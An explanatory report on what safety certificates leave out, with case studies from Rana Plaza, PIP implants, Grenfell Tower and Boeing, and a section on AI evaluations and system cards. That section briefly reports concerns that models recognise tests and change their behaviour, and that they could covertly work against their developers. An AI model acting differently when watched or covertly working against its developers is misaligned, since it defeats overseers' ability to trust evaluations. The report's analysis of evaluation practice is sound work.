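# What safety certificates based on partial testing leave out and take for granted

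## What does a safety certificate state, and what does it rest on?

A safety certificate is a formal statement by an assessor that something meets specified criteria. It can cover a kettle, a lift, a welding process or the way a company runs its factory. In some industries the law or a contract requires a certificate, and elsewhere companies seek one to win customers' trust.

Safety certification is an old practice. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the TÜV inspection bodies, which now inspect everything from cars to medical devices, back to that association.

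An assessor can examine only some hazards, under some conditions, a limited number of times. People who buy the product or work beside it often take the certificate to mean that the product is safe. Both sides may be acting in good faith, and everything in the certificate may be true, but the limits of the testing get lost somewhere between the laboratory's file and the sticker on the box.

### The full form of a certified statement

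ISO and IEC, which write international standards, define certification in *Conformity assessment* (2020) as a third party's statement that a thing fulfils specified requirements. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. If the supplier issues the statement, it is called a declaration. A specified requirement is any "need or expectation that is stated", so certification does not cover unstated needs. The resulting assurance carries no legal guarantee of its own, and none of these definitions mentions safety.

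Written out in full, a certified statement has six parts:

> System S, in configuration K, meets criteria C under conditions E, on the evidence of tests T, as of date t.

In everyday use, people shorten this to "S is safe", which drops four of the six parts and reduces C, a list of particular requirements, to one word. Certification practice encourages some of this shortening. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to how certification schemes work, counts marks, labels and website listings as statements of conformity alongside certificates, and a mark has no room for E or T. The draft also gives "safe to use" as an example of a general requirement that a scheme might adopt.

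The claim also becomes broader during the assessment. Under the draft, a laboratory's results apply only to the items it tested. The certifier reviews those results, makes a decision, and issues a statement that can cover the whole object. Between the testing and the statement, somebody has judged that what held for the sample holds for the rest. That judgement may be excellent, but a reader who sees only the certificate cannot check it.

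### An invented example: the gas heater

In an invented example, a company makes the Model H, a portable gas heater with an electric fan and igniter. It sends one unit to a laboratory, which looks for electrical faults in a ventilated test room and finds none.

| Part | What it pins down | The Model H certificate |
|---|---|---|
| S, system | The thing assessed | The Model H portable gas heater |
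| K, configuration | The exact version and settings | The first production version, with its original fan |
| C, criteria | The requirements it must meet | Limits on shock, short circuits and overheating wires |
| E, conditions | The circumstances in which the result holds | A ventilated room |
| T, tests | The evidence | One round of tests on one unit |
| t, date | When the result held | 1 March |

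A shop advertises the heater as "certified safe", and a customer uses it in a caravan with the windows shut.

The certificate's scope, meaning the hazards, parts, versions and conditions that the assessment set out to examine, covers only electrical faults. It excludes carbon monoxide, a colourless, odourless gas that a gas burner gives off when it runs short of air and that can kill people in a closed room. Because this hazard was outside the scope, the laboratory made no mistake in leaving it out.

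The shut caravan is an unexamined condition, because the laboratory ran the heater in moving air. It assumed that owners would do the same, and the certificate's conclusion depends on that assumption, which nobody checked. The wiring may run hotter in the caravan than it did on the test bench, so the certificate does not apply there even to electrical faults, the one subject it covers. If the company switches to a cheaper fan in May, the certificate also does not cover the heater then on sale, because the laboratory tested the earlier version in March.

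One unit is also too small a sample. If one heater in five leaves the factory with a loose wire, a heater picked at random still has a four-in-five chance of passing, and the company may not have picked the test unit at random.

The excluded hazard, the unexamined condition and the shortage of trials are worth distinguishing because money spent on one may do nothing for the others. A laboratory that tested a thousand Model H heaters for electrical faults in its ventilated room would learn a great deal about loose wires and nothing about carbon monoxide. Coverage, the share of the relevant hazards or conditions of use that the tests examined, would not change. One carbon monoxide reading, on one heater in one closed room, would widen coverage without relieving the shortage of trials. The gaps can also combine, because a closed room starves the burner of air, which can make it produce carbon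 monoxide.

The example is close to real practice. In type 1a, the simplest product scheme in the 2025 ISO/IEC draft, the certifier examines one or more samples and issues a certificate for the product type. The certifier's attestation does not cover units the factory makes afterwards, but the certifier may allow the manufacturer to cite the certificate in its own declaration that later units conform. The buyer of the five-thousandth heater would then be relying on the manufacturer's declaration, supported by the certifier's examination of one or more samples. More demanding schemes add surveillance, in which the certifier keeps taking samples from the factory or the market, or keeps inspecting the production line.

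### Certificates for products, processes and management systems

The maker of the Model H might print quite a different certificate on the same box. ISO 9001 is a standard for quality management, and a certificate to it concerns how a company works: whether it finds out what customers and the law require, monitors its products, corrects faults and deals with complaints. In IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, an association of the national bodies that vet certifiers, warn that the standard sets requirements for the management system and not for the products. Certification should give confidence that the company can consistently deliver what customers and regulations require. It does not imply that anyone has certified the product itself. (The text is an older one. IAF's *Expected outcomes of management systems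 certification* (2019) announced a successor that deals with management systems in general.)

A process certificate is more closely tied to the product. For a welding process, the assessor can test and inspect a sample of the finished welds as well as the procedure. But the certificate covers only the process, so any particular joint may still be bad.

One scheme can also mix types of statement. The 2025 draft describes a scheme in which a third party certifies a company's environmental management, while the company itself declares that its product meets requirements on recycled material. A shopper who saw a single green logo would be unlikely to know which claim the third party had checked.

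### Who writes the criteria, sets the scope and pays

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, and it forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. Separate certification bodies issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies assess these certifiers for competence and impartiality, but accreditation is not compulsory, and a certifier without it is not necessarily bad.

A certifier applies a standard under the rules of a scheme. The scheme owner decides which objects the scheme covers, which requirements apply and how assessors must proceed. The owner can be a government authority, a trade association or the certification body itself, so a certifier may be applying its own rules.

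Several parties therefore help set the scope. The scheme owner lists the requirements. The manufacturer chooses which certificates to apply for and which version to submit, unless the law specifies them. The certifier decides whatever the scheme leaves open, which can be a lot. The 2025 draft cautions that loosely written rules can lead to significant differences between assessments under the same scheme. The maker of the Model H broke no rule of the electrical scheme by applying only for an electrical certificate.

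The company under assessment commonly pays the assessor. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research finding that financial auditors systematically favour conclusions that management likes. For AI, they propose a common fund, financed mainly by the developers, that would select and pay the assessors. Being paid by the company does not make an assessor's findings false, but it probably influences what is tested more easily than it influences the results, because an assessor can leave carbon monoxide off the order form without the dishonesty needed to fake a reading.

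### AI evaluations and system cards

Few AI models receive a certificate in any of these senses. Their developers release them based on evaluations. A model is the trained program underneath a product such as a chatbot, and testers typically evaluate it by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing the responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* separates tests of what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, from tests for bad behaviour such as lying, and from reviews of the company's own safety procedures. Testers also use red-teaming, which Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes as deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning.

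Much of this testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the systems, as Kumari reported in November 2026. Government institutes do some of it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) credit the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with finding safety problems before release that developers then addressed. Nonprofit groups such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio also test models, and commercial firms have begun to do so. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. A few days later more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), under which such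 evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. System cards often cite the findings of outside evaluators, meaning bodies other than the developer that test a system or review the developer's evidence. The card and the outside report serve the purpose of a certificate, though neither is one, because they inform the decision to release and provide much of the evidence available to the public. They are therefore sign-offs, meaning decisions or published conclusions that treat a system as safe enough to use or release. The six-part form fits them well enough. S is the model, K is the version and the safeguards around it, and E is the set-up in which the testers ran it.

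C is the most problematic part. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko found in September 2026 that no standard yet defined a rigorous AI audit. Developers largely follow their own frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and they also have great influence over T. SecureBio, which tests models for dangerous biological abilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. It received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

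OpenAI's newest arrangement shows how the scope of an assessment is settled. On 16 November 2026 the company named four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, METR will assess monitoring and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended), Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The assessors may publish once OpenAI has redacted confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Critics quoted there call the access very narrow and well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent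 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons and will choose which staff it may interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the public radio report supports the main complaint. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

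Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, work by an outside body still counts as first-party, meaning the supplier's own, if the supplier controls that body. OpenAI does not control the four assessors in that sense, and they write their own findings, but it had a large say in what they will get to see.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to tell readers how much an auditor took on trust. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

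### Why testing is always partial

Testing has to be partial, because no laboratory can run a heater in every room, at every altitude, after every kind of wear. A laboratory can test every unit, and the 2025 draft allows for this in schemes that certify a whole batch, but if the heaters go through only electrical tests, none of them has been tested for carbon monoxide. Tests also cost money. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2012), an earlier draft of the same guide, states that product certification works best when it delivers the required confidence with the fewest possible resources. That aim is sensible if someone has considered what the certificate's reader needs to be confident about.

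Complete testing is even less feasible for AI systems. Users can type anything, and a model that answers properly at first may give harmful information after a user has gradually shifted the context, as Kumari points out. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, unlike a heater, which burns the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results mean much outside the test settings. He also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue some very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce could not say whether today's evaluations are sufficient, but he counts their results among the best evidence the industry has.

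Testing is always incomplete, so complaining that it was is rarely useful. It is better to argue about how the assessor words the claim. Financial auditors and safety engineers have long had conventions for signing off on incomplete evidence, such as the qualified opinion and the safety case. For AI, Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and validity conditions, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding, since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. For the Model H, the equivalent would be two more sentences on the box: "We tested one heater for electrical faults, in a ventilated room. We did not test for carbon monoxide."

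## How does a serious hazard end up outside the scope of a certificate?

The company ordered an electrical test of the Model H heater, and the laboratory carried one out. Nobody hid the carbon monoxide from the laboratory. Assessors criticized after a disaster can similarly argue that a narrow scope is legitimate, provided they state it and do the work inside it properly. The principle is hard to fault, since no assessor can examine everything. Whether it excuses a particular assessor depends on who chose the scope, who knew about the hazard, and whether the people at risk could have found out what the assessor had left out.

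### Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, a building in Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013. The collapse killed 1,130 people and injured 2,520, according to *Court of Appeal Affirms Decision to Dismiss the Rana Plaza Class Action*, the law firm Bennett Jones' summary of a Canadian judgment. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Loblaws & Bureau Veritas class action lawsuit (re Rana Plaza collapse, Bangladesh)* puts the deaths at 1,132.

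Two inspection firms had carried out social audits of factories in the Rana Plaza building in 2011 and 2012. A social audit checks a factory against a code of conduct on matters such as pay, hours, child labour and workplace safety. The Canadian retailer Loblaws, which sold clothes made in the building, hired the French firm Bureau Veritas. According to BHR Law's *Das v George Weston*, Loblaws chose a "basic social audit" both times, which covered some workplace safety criteria but not the building's structural integrity or its compliance with building codes. Yet Loblaws' contracts required suppliers to obey local laws and regulations, as the victims' lawyers later pointed out. Loblaws' chairman later acknowledged that workers had faced "unacceptable risk".

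The other firm was TÜV India, an affiliate of the German company TÜV Rheinland. In June 2012 it audited Phantom Apparels, a factory on one floor of the building. TÜV Rheinland replied to critics that nobody had asked it to inspect the building's structure. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* cites this reply as an example of a wider problem, that debatable choices about scope are mistaken for technical details of audit design. This seems right, because a buyer who selects a "basic" audit probably doesn't think of that as deciding to leave the building's structure unchecked.

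The argument from scope helped the defendants in court. Injured workers and bereaved families sued Loblaws and Bureau Veritas in Ontario, where a judge dismissed the case in 2017, partly because the time limit under Bangladeshi law had expired. The Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in 2018. According to Apparel Insider's *Canadian court dismisses Rana Plaza class action*, the appeal judges reasoned that Loblaws had little control over the factories, had no special knowledge of structural safety, and had never undertaken to audit for it. They also considered it plain and obvious that Bureau Veritas owed the victims no duty of care.

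In 2016 the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights and other groups filed a complaint against TÜV Rheinland under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to OECD Watch, they allege, among other things, that the firm's audit report described the quality of the building's construction. If it did, the firm's reply that construction was outside the audit's scope is much weaker, because readers of the report would have found a comment on it.

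The German government office that handles such complaints tried to mediate, but the parties disagreed too deeply about how social audits should work, and the office closed the case in June 2018. TÜV Rheinland announced in *Bangladesh* (2018) that the office had ruled out any joint responsibility on the company's part. The OECD summary of the case mentions no such finding. It reports that the office regretted the parties' failure to agree and recommended that they keep discussing how to improve social audits. Suggested topics included the transparency of audit reports and whether factory owners should pay for audits of their own factories, according to *OECD complaint against TÜV Rheinland*, a press release from FEMNET, one of the complainants.

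### PIP breast implants

Unlike at Rana Plaza, where a customer chose the scope, European law largely set the scope for the silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The implants were in Class III, the highest risk class for medical devices, and PIP could sell them in the EU only after an assessment by a notified body, a certifier that a member state has designated for this work. Under the procedure that applied to PIP, called full quality assurance, the notified body audited the company's quality system and examined a dossier on the product's design, but neither step required it to cut open an implant.

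The implant manufacturer PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland as its certifier. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), recorded that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had made implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

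An announced audit of a quality system compares a company's written procedures with what the company shows the auditor that day. A manufacturer could pass every audit by using the approved silicone on visiting days and something cheaper the rest of the year. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP breast implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012, argued that the certifier would have discovered PIP's substitution by checking its delivery notes and invoices. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued the certifier for €40,000.

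Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that announced visits were sufficient when nothing suggested improper production, and that certification was not meant to protect patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical devices directive required.

The EU judges disagreed with the German appeal court about the purpose of certification. They held that the notified body's involvement is meant to protect the people who end up with the devices. But a notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. The directive permits all three, and several parties argued that notified bodies should therefore have broad discretion over whether to use them. The Court accepted some discretion, but said that notified bodies must act with due diligence and have a "duty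 to be alert". Once they have evidence that a device may not comply, they must take all necessary steps to establish whether it can keep its certificate.

This duty applies only once the certifier has evidence of a problem. A certifier that doesn't have to check the invoices or test the silicone is less likely to find any, so it will have to act less often. Testing every manufacturer's products for fraud would be expensive, though, and most manufacturers are not fraudsters. A few unannounced visits and random samples would have been a cheap compromise, and the directive already allowed them.

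The Court also held that the directive itself gave patients no right to compensation from a negligent certifier, leaving national law to decide when one had to pay. According to National Law Review's *European Court of Justice to Clarify Device Liability of Notified Bodies*, written while the case was pending, claimants had already won verdicts against TÜV Rheinland in French courts, unlike in the German lower courts. The article expressed hope that the ruling would prevent such divergence, but the Court allowed it to continue by leaving liability to national law.

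TÜV Rheinland could defend its scope better than most, since the scope was lawful and published in an annex to the directive. But few patients read the annex before surgery. They had a doctor and the CE mark, which manufacturers may put on a device once it has passed the required assessment.

### Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017 (Specification Online, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report*, 2024). The flames spread fast mainly because of the cladding, an aluminium panel with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The panel, Reynobond 55 PE, had a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certifier of building products. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of the Phase 2 report, reconstructs how the panel's manufacturer,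 Arconic, obtained that certificate in January 2008.

Specialist fabricators either cut the flat panels to size and riveted them to a frame, or scored and folded them into trays, called cassettes, that hung on hidden rails. Grenfell Tower had cassettes. Cassettes are more dangerous than riveted panels in a fire because the cuts expose more of the core and the folded edges can trap molten polyethylene. They also have no rivets to hold the aluminium skin in place, so it can deform and expose the core to the flames.

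Arconic had the riveted and cassette forms of its panel tested at CSTB, the French national testing organisation for construction, in December 2004. The riveted panel achieved Class B on the European scale, which runs from A1, the best, to F. CSTB stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was releasing heat at more than 400 kilowatts. Arconic's staff treated this as a rogue result, a view that further tests did not support, and told the market that the panel was Class B in either form.

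| CSTB tests | Riveted panel | Folded cassette |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | Class B | Stopped early, no class |
| 2010 (riveted) and 2011 (cassette) | Class B | Stopped early, then Class E after a test with a small flame |
| July 2013 | Class C | Stopped early, Class E |
| Reports of December 2014 | Class C | Class E |

Even the Class B results are doubtful. Claude Wehrle, an Arconic technical manager, wrote in 2016 that the company had achieved the 2004 result by "arranging" the system to pass. The 2004 and 2010 tests also used a wider air gap behind the panel than builders typically leave.

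Arconic gave the BBA only one result from this table, the 2004 riveted one. Its contract required it to disclose all available test data, and the BBA had asked for fire data on the standard panel without limiting the request to one form. In a 2010 email, Wehrle wrote that the cassette's failure to reach Class B had to stay "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the cassette test.

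The BBA was therefore deceived, but it also had enough information to notice the gap. CSTB's classification report limited Class B to the riveted form. The BBA's project manager thought the fixing method was irrelevant because he was assessing the panel as it left the factory. His reasoning made little sense, because the European test behind the Class B rating requires a panel in the form builders will use.

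The client, Arconic, had suggested this scope. At a meeting in 2006, its representative proposed certifying Reynobond as a material instead of as a cladding system, and a handwritten amendment to the final contract changed "wall cladding system" to "wall cladding panels". John Albon of the BBA told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that it was up to the client to decide exactly what the BBA would assess, and that the BBA would not resist without a good reason. The amendment removed the question of fixing from the assessment, but the BBA still described and illustrated both forms of fixing in the certificate without distinguishing how they behaved in a fire.

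The BBA had fire data for one form of the panel but issued a certificate for two, so the certificate cannot be defended on the ground that its scope was narrow and clearly stated. Arconic also argued that designers were responsible for choosing suitable products and that the certificate recorded only what the panel could achieve in some configurations. The Inquiry agreed that designers must check suitability, but they needed accurate information to do so, and Arconic had withheld it.

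Later reviews did not correct the mistake. The BBA confirmed the certificate on 24 June 2011, five days before CSTB told Arconic that it had again stopped the cassette test. For the next review, the BBA wrote to Arconic at least twelve times to ask for new information. It had received no adequate answer by January 2015, when it completed the review using publicly available material. At the time, it did not routinely suspend certificates when manufacturers failed to reply. Meanwhile, in early 2014, Arconic had reclassified both forms of the panel as Class E. Less than three months later, its UK sales representative sent the old certificate, without comment, to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower.

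### Why the hazards dropped out

In all three cases the assessors used criteria written for another purpose. Codes of conduct for garment factories deal mainly with how employers treat workers, and a quality-system audit deals with a company's procedures. At Grenfell the criterion was Class 0, a British rating based on two tests of how readily a product spreads flame over its surface and adds to a fire. British guidance accepted it for the outer surface of tall buildings. Only the fire-retardant version of Reynobond had passed those tests, but the BBA wrote that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". By 2015 NHBC, a large private provider of building inspections, was warning the government that even a Class 0 panel could help a fire to spread.

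A familiar criterion can also make people ignore other evidence. Arconic's UK sales representative knew that the panel had fallen to Class E. She told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that she had not told customers because she understood that Class 0 was what counted in Britain. The Inquiry criticised her for this, but her explanation shows how people can come to treat a criterion that buyers ask for as a measure of safety in general.

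The paying client's influence differed in each case. Loblaws chose an audit with a limited scope, and Arconic negotiated the description of its product and some of the certificate's wording. PIP could choose its certifier, but the law set the minimum depth of the assessment. The common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose for paying AI assessors might therefore have helped more at Grenfell than at PIP, where an independently paid certifier could still have made eight announced visits without testing any silicone.

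A certificate can also miss a serious hazard when responsibility for safety checks is divided. An auditor who inspects one factory at a time, as TÜV India did on one floor of Rana Plaza, has no obvious place to record the risk that the whole building will collapse. At Grenfell, CSTB had test results for both forms of the panel but treated its reports as confidential to the customer. The BBA had asked CSTB to report production failures but not to share its test data. When the BBA began inspecting Arconic's factory itself, its inspectors looked at production and left fire data to the project managers, who waited for Arconic to send it. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, at no time between the first assessment and the disaster did anyone at the BBA have expertise in how materials react to fire.

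The national accreditation body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), supervised the BBA. UKAS was supposed to examine the BBA's scheme for wall and cladding products at least once every four years, but did so only once between 2008 and 2016. Its assessors returned a month after the fire and looked specifically at the Reynobond certificate. They reported that appropriate test data supported it, but missed that the data covered only riveted panels. Another layer of oversight does not help much if each layer checks that the one below followed its procedures and none compares the test report with the product on the wall.

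Finally, certificates and test results reach people who never see their conditions, and a stated limit is of little use if the seller ignores it and the buyer does not look for it. The BBA did state one limit on the Reynobond certificate, warning that other colours might not perform as well in a fire. It considered the certificate valid for only three finishes, but Arconic used it to sell every colour, including the Smoke Silver on Grenfell Tower.

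The insulation manufacturer Kingspan similarly applied a test result too broadly. Builders used a small amount of its K15 foam on the tower. In 2005 K15 had done well in a large-scale fire test as part of a wall faced with non-combustible cement-based boards that nobody would install on a real building. The result applied only to that combination of materials. By 2008 a Kingspan employee had told his managers that the testing organisation was "adamant that approval only applies to what is tested". Kingspan still marketed K15 as generally suitable for buildings over 18 metres high. The foam was combustible, and British guidance allowed it at that height only as part of a wall system that had itself passed a large-scale fire test.

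The Grenfell Tower Inquiry took a milder view of Siderise, which made the tower's cavity barriers. These strips stop fire spreading through the gap behind the cladding, and some swell in the heat to close it. A laboratory had tested the swelling type between concrete lintels and warned that the results might not apply to other surroundings. Siderise left this warning out of its datasheet and wrote that the barrier "fully closes the ventilated air gap in the event of a fire". The Inquiry found no intention to mislead. It thought a competent designer would realise that a barrier cannot seal a gap against a panel that has bent or fallen off. But less expert people also read datasheets, so Siderise should have stated this limitation explicitly.

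That is a stricter version of the certifiers' own principle, because it requires the stated limits to be clear to everyone who can be expected to rely on the result. The auditors at Rana Plaza could meet the original version by agreeing the scope with their clients. To meet the stricter one, they would have had to make sure that anyone relying on the audit, including the people working in the building, knew it had not covered the structure.

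## What happens when a certificate depends on an assumption nobody tested?

An assessor can examine the right hazard and still reach the wrong conclusion. Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if software on the 737 MAX wrongly pushed the nose down, or if a battery cell on the 787 short-circuited. Both hazards were within the scope of the assessment, unlike the building's structure at Rana Plaza. But each conclusion depended on an assumption that nobody had properly checked.

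### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines, which tended to push the nose further up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added a software function called MCAS to counter this. If an angle sensor gave too high a reading while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

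A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the first flight and about 59 degrees higher on the second, and MCAS responded to the false reading both times. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, then examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS.

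According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing tested unintended MCAS activation in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier, and the nose went down. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement regardless of its cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor.

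A faulty sensor on a real aircraft does more than activate MCAS. On both accident flights, the captain's control column shook, which normally warns of a stall, and the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes, which set off further alerts. The Ethiopian crew also got a general caution alert. Boeing's simulator tests included none of these effects, and neither did the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed.

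Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the force on the column and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes flipping two switches to cut off the electric trim. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The FAA's flight test guide reads, "It is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action".

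Boeing classed failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. It rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it expected pilots to respond in time. This rating meant that the failure would be rare and might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. Boeing then had to show the FAA that each system supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard, but not the stricter ones for a hazardous or catastrophic one. The assumption about pilots therefore also helped to determine how closely anyone examined the sensors. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it repeated the pilot evaluations in a simulator and kept the rating. The repeated tests could not show the effect of alerts that they left out.

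Three crews eventually faced the real combination. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, different pilots had the same fault on the same aircraft. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again. That crew landed safely. On the next flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it with electric trim each time, but did not fully counter the last few activations. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already out of trim. According to the flight data, they appear to have reconnected the electric trim later, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

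Boeing's rating depended on the assumption that pilots would handle the failure promptly. The first crew showed that pilots could handle it, but the NTSB found that none of the three crews' responses matched the assumptions. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in the announcement of its recommendations that the report did not analyse the accident crews' actions.

The FAA let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond appropriately partly because manufacturers also had to show that their warnings and controls were designed to minimise crew errors. That is difficult to show without examining the warnings that occur together. The NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess the MAX with all possible alerts in mind, and that other manufacturers do the same for their airliners. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots. The FAA and industry had noted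 in a joint study in 2002 that existing methods of assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

### Boeing 787 battery

The 787 was to be the first large airliner with permanently installed lithium-ion batteries. Each of its two main batteries held eight cells containing a flammable liquid. A short circuit inside a cell can cause thermal runaway, in which the cell heats itself faster and faster until it vents smoke and gas. The FAA knew this chemistry was more prone to thermal runaway than older types, and it wrote nine special conditions for the battery.

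The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) describes the test Boeing mainly relied on. In November 2006 GS Yuasa, the battery's Japanese manufacturer, drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell heated up and vented smoke. The neighbouring cells got hotter but did not vent. Boeing concluded that a failing cell would not set off the others or start a fire.

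Boeing's assessment rated venting with fire as catastrophic and venting without fire as hazardous. The rules it followed required catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours on average, and hazardous ones less than once in 10 million. Boeing identified overcharging as the only known cause of fire and designed protections against it to meet the stricter limit. It classed internal short circuits as hazardous because it assumed they would affect only one cell.

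Boeing then had to estimate how often a cell would vent. GS Yuasa had no service history for the new cell, so it used data from about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. Boeing used these data to derive a rate of about one venting in 10 million flight hours. In its analysis, GS Yuasa did not compare the industrial cells' use and surroundings with conditions on an aircraft. The company acknowledged some difference in chemistry but argued that this could change only the effect of a failure, not its probability.

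On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. The passengers and crew had already left, but one firefighter was slightly injured. The aircraft had flown for only 169 hours. Nine days later a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. By then the whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours.

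It is easy to work out how surprising this should have been if Boeing's rate was correct. If ventings occur independently and at a constant rate, the number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events:

> Expected events = 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052
>
> Probability of two or more = 1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135

That is about 1.4 chances in 100,000. If the predicted rate applied to each battery separately, the aircraft's two batteries would double the expected number to 0.0104 and raise the probability to about 5 in 100,000, which is still very small. The fleet had suffered one event per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but bad luck is a poor explanation for them. A shared manufacturing defect or design weakness would also break the assumption that the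 events were independent.

The fire also contradicted the assumption about spreading, because thermal runaway had passed from one cell to the others. Investigators then repeated the nail test under different conditions. The NTSB worked with the testing company UL, and the Japan Transport Safety Board ran three tests of its own.

| Nail test | Battery set-up | Temperature | Did the failure spread? |
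|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | Preproduction battery, case not grounded | That of a typical flight, about 10–15°C | No |
| NTSB and UL | Case not grounded | 70°C | Yes, to all the other cells |
| Japan, test at high temperature | Case grounded, charger connected | 70°C | Yes |
| Japan, test at moderate temperature | Case grounded, charger connected | 30°C | Yes |
| Japan, ungrounded test | Case not grounded | 30°C | No |

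Nothing suggests that the result of GS Yuasa's 2006 nail test was false. But the test battery was not grounded or connected to a charger, as the aircraft's battery was, and it was not tested at 70°C, the highest permitted operating temperature. GS Yuasa also did not repeat the test on several batteries or on the final design. Boeing and its suppliers told the NTSB that they had done other nail tests on whole batteries, but no records were available for it to review.

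There had been other warnings. In November 2006, the same month as the nail test, a development battery caught fire while charging at a supplier. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging of another cell. In a 2009 test of the electrical system, one cell vented without setting off the rest. The NTSB argued that this result did not confirm that a failure would stay within one cell, because the test was not designed to study how failures spread.

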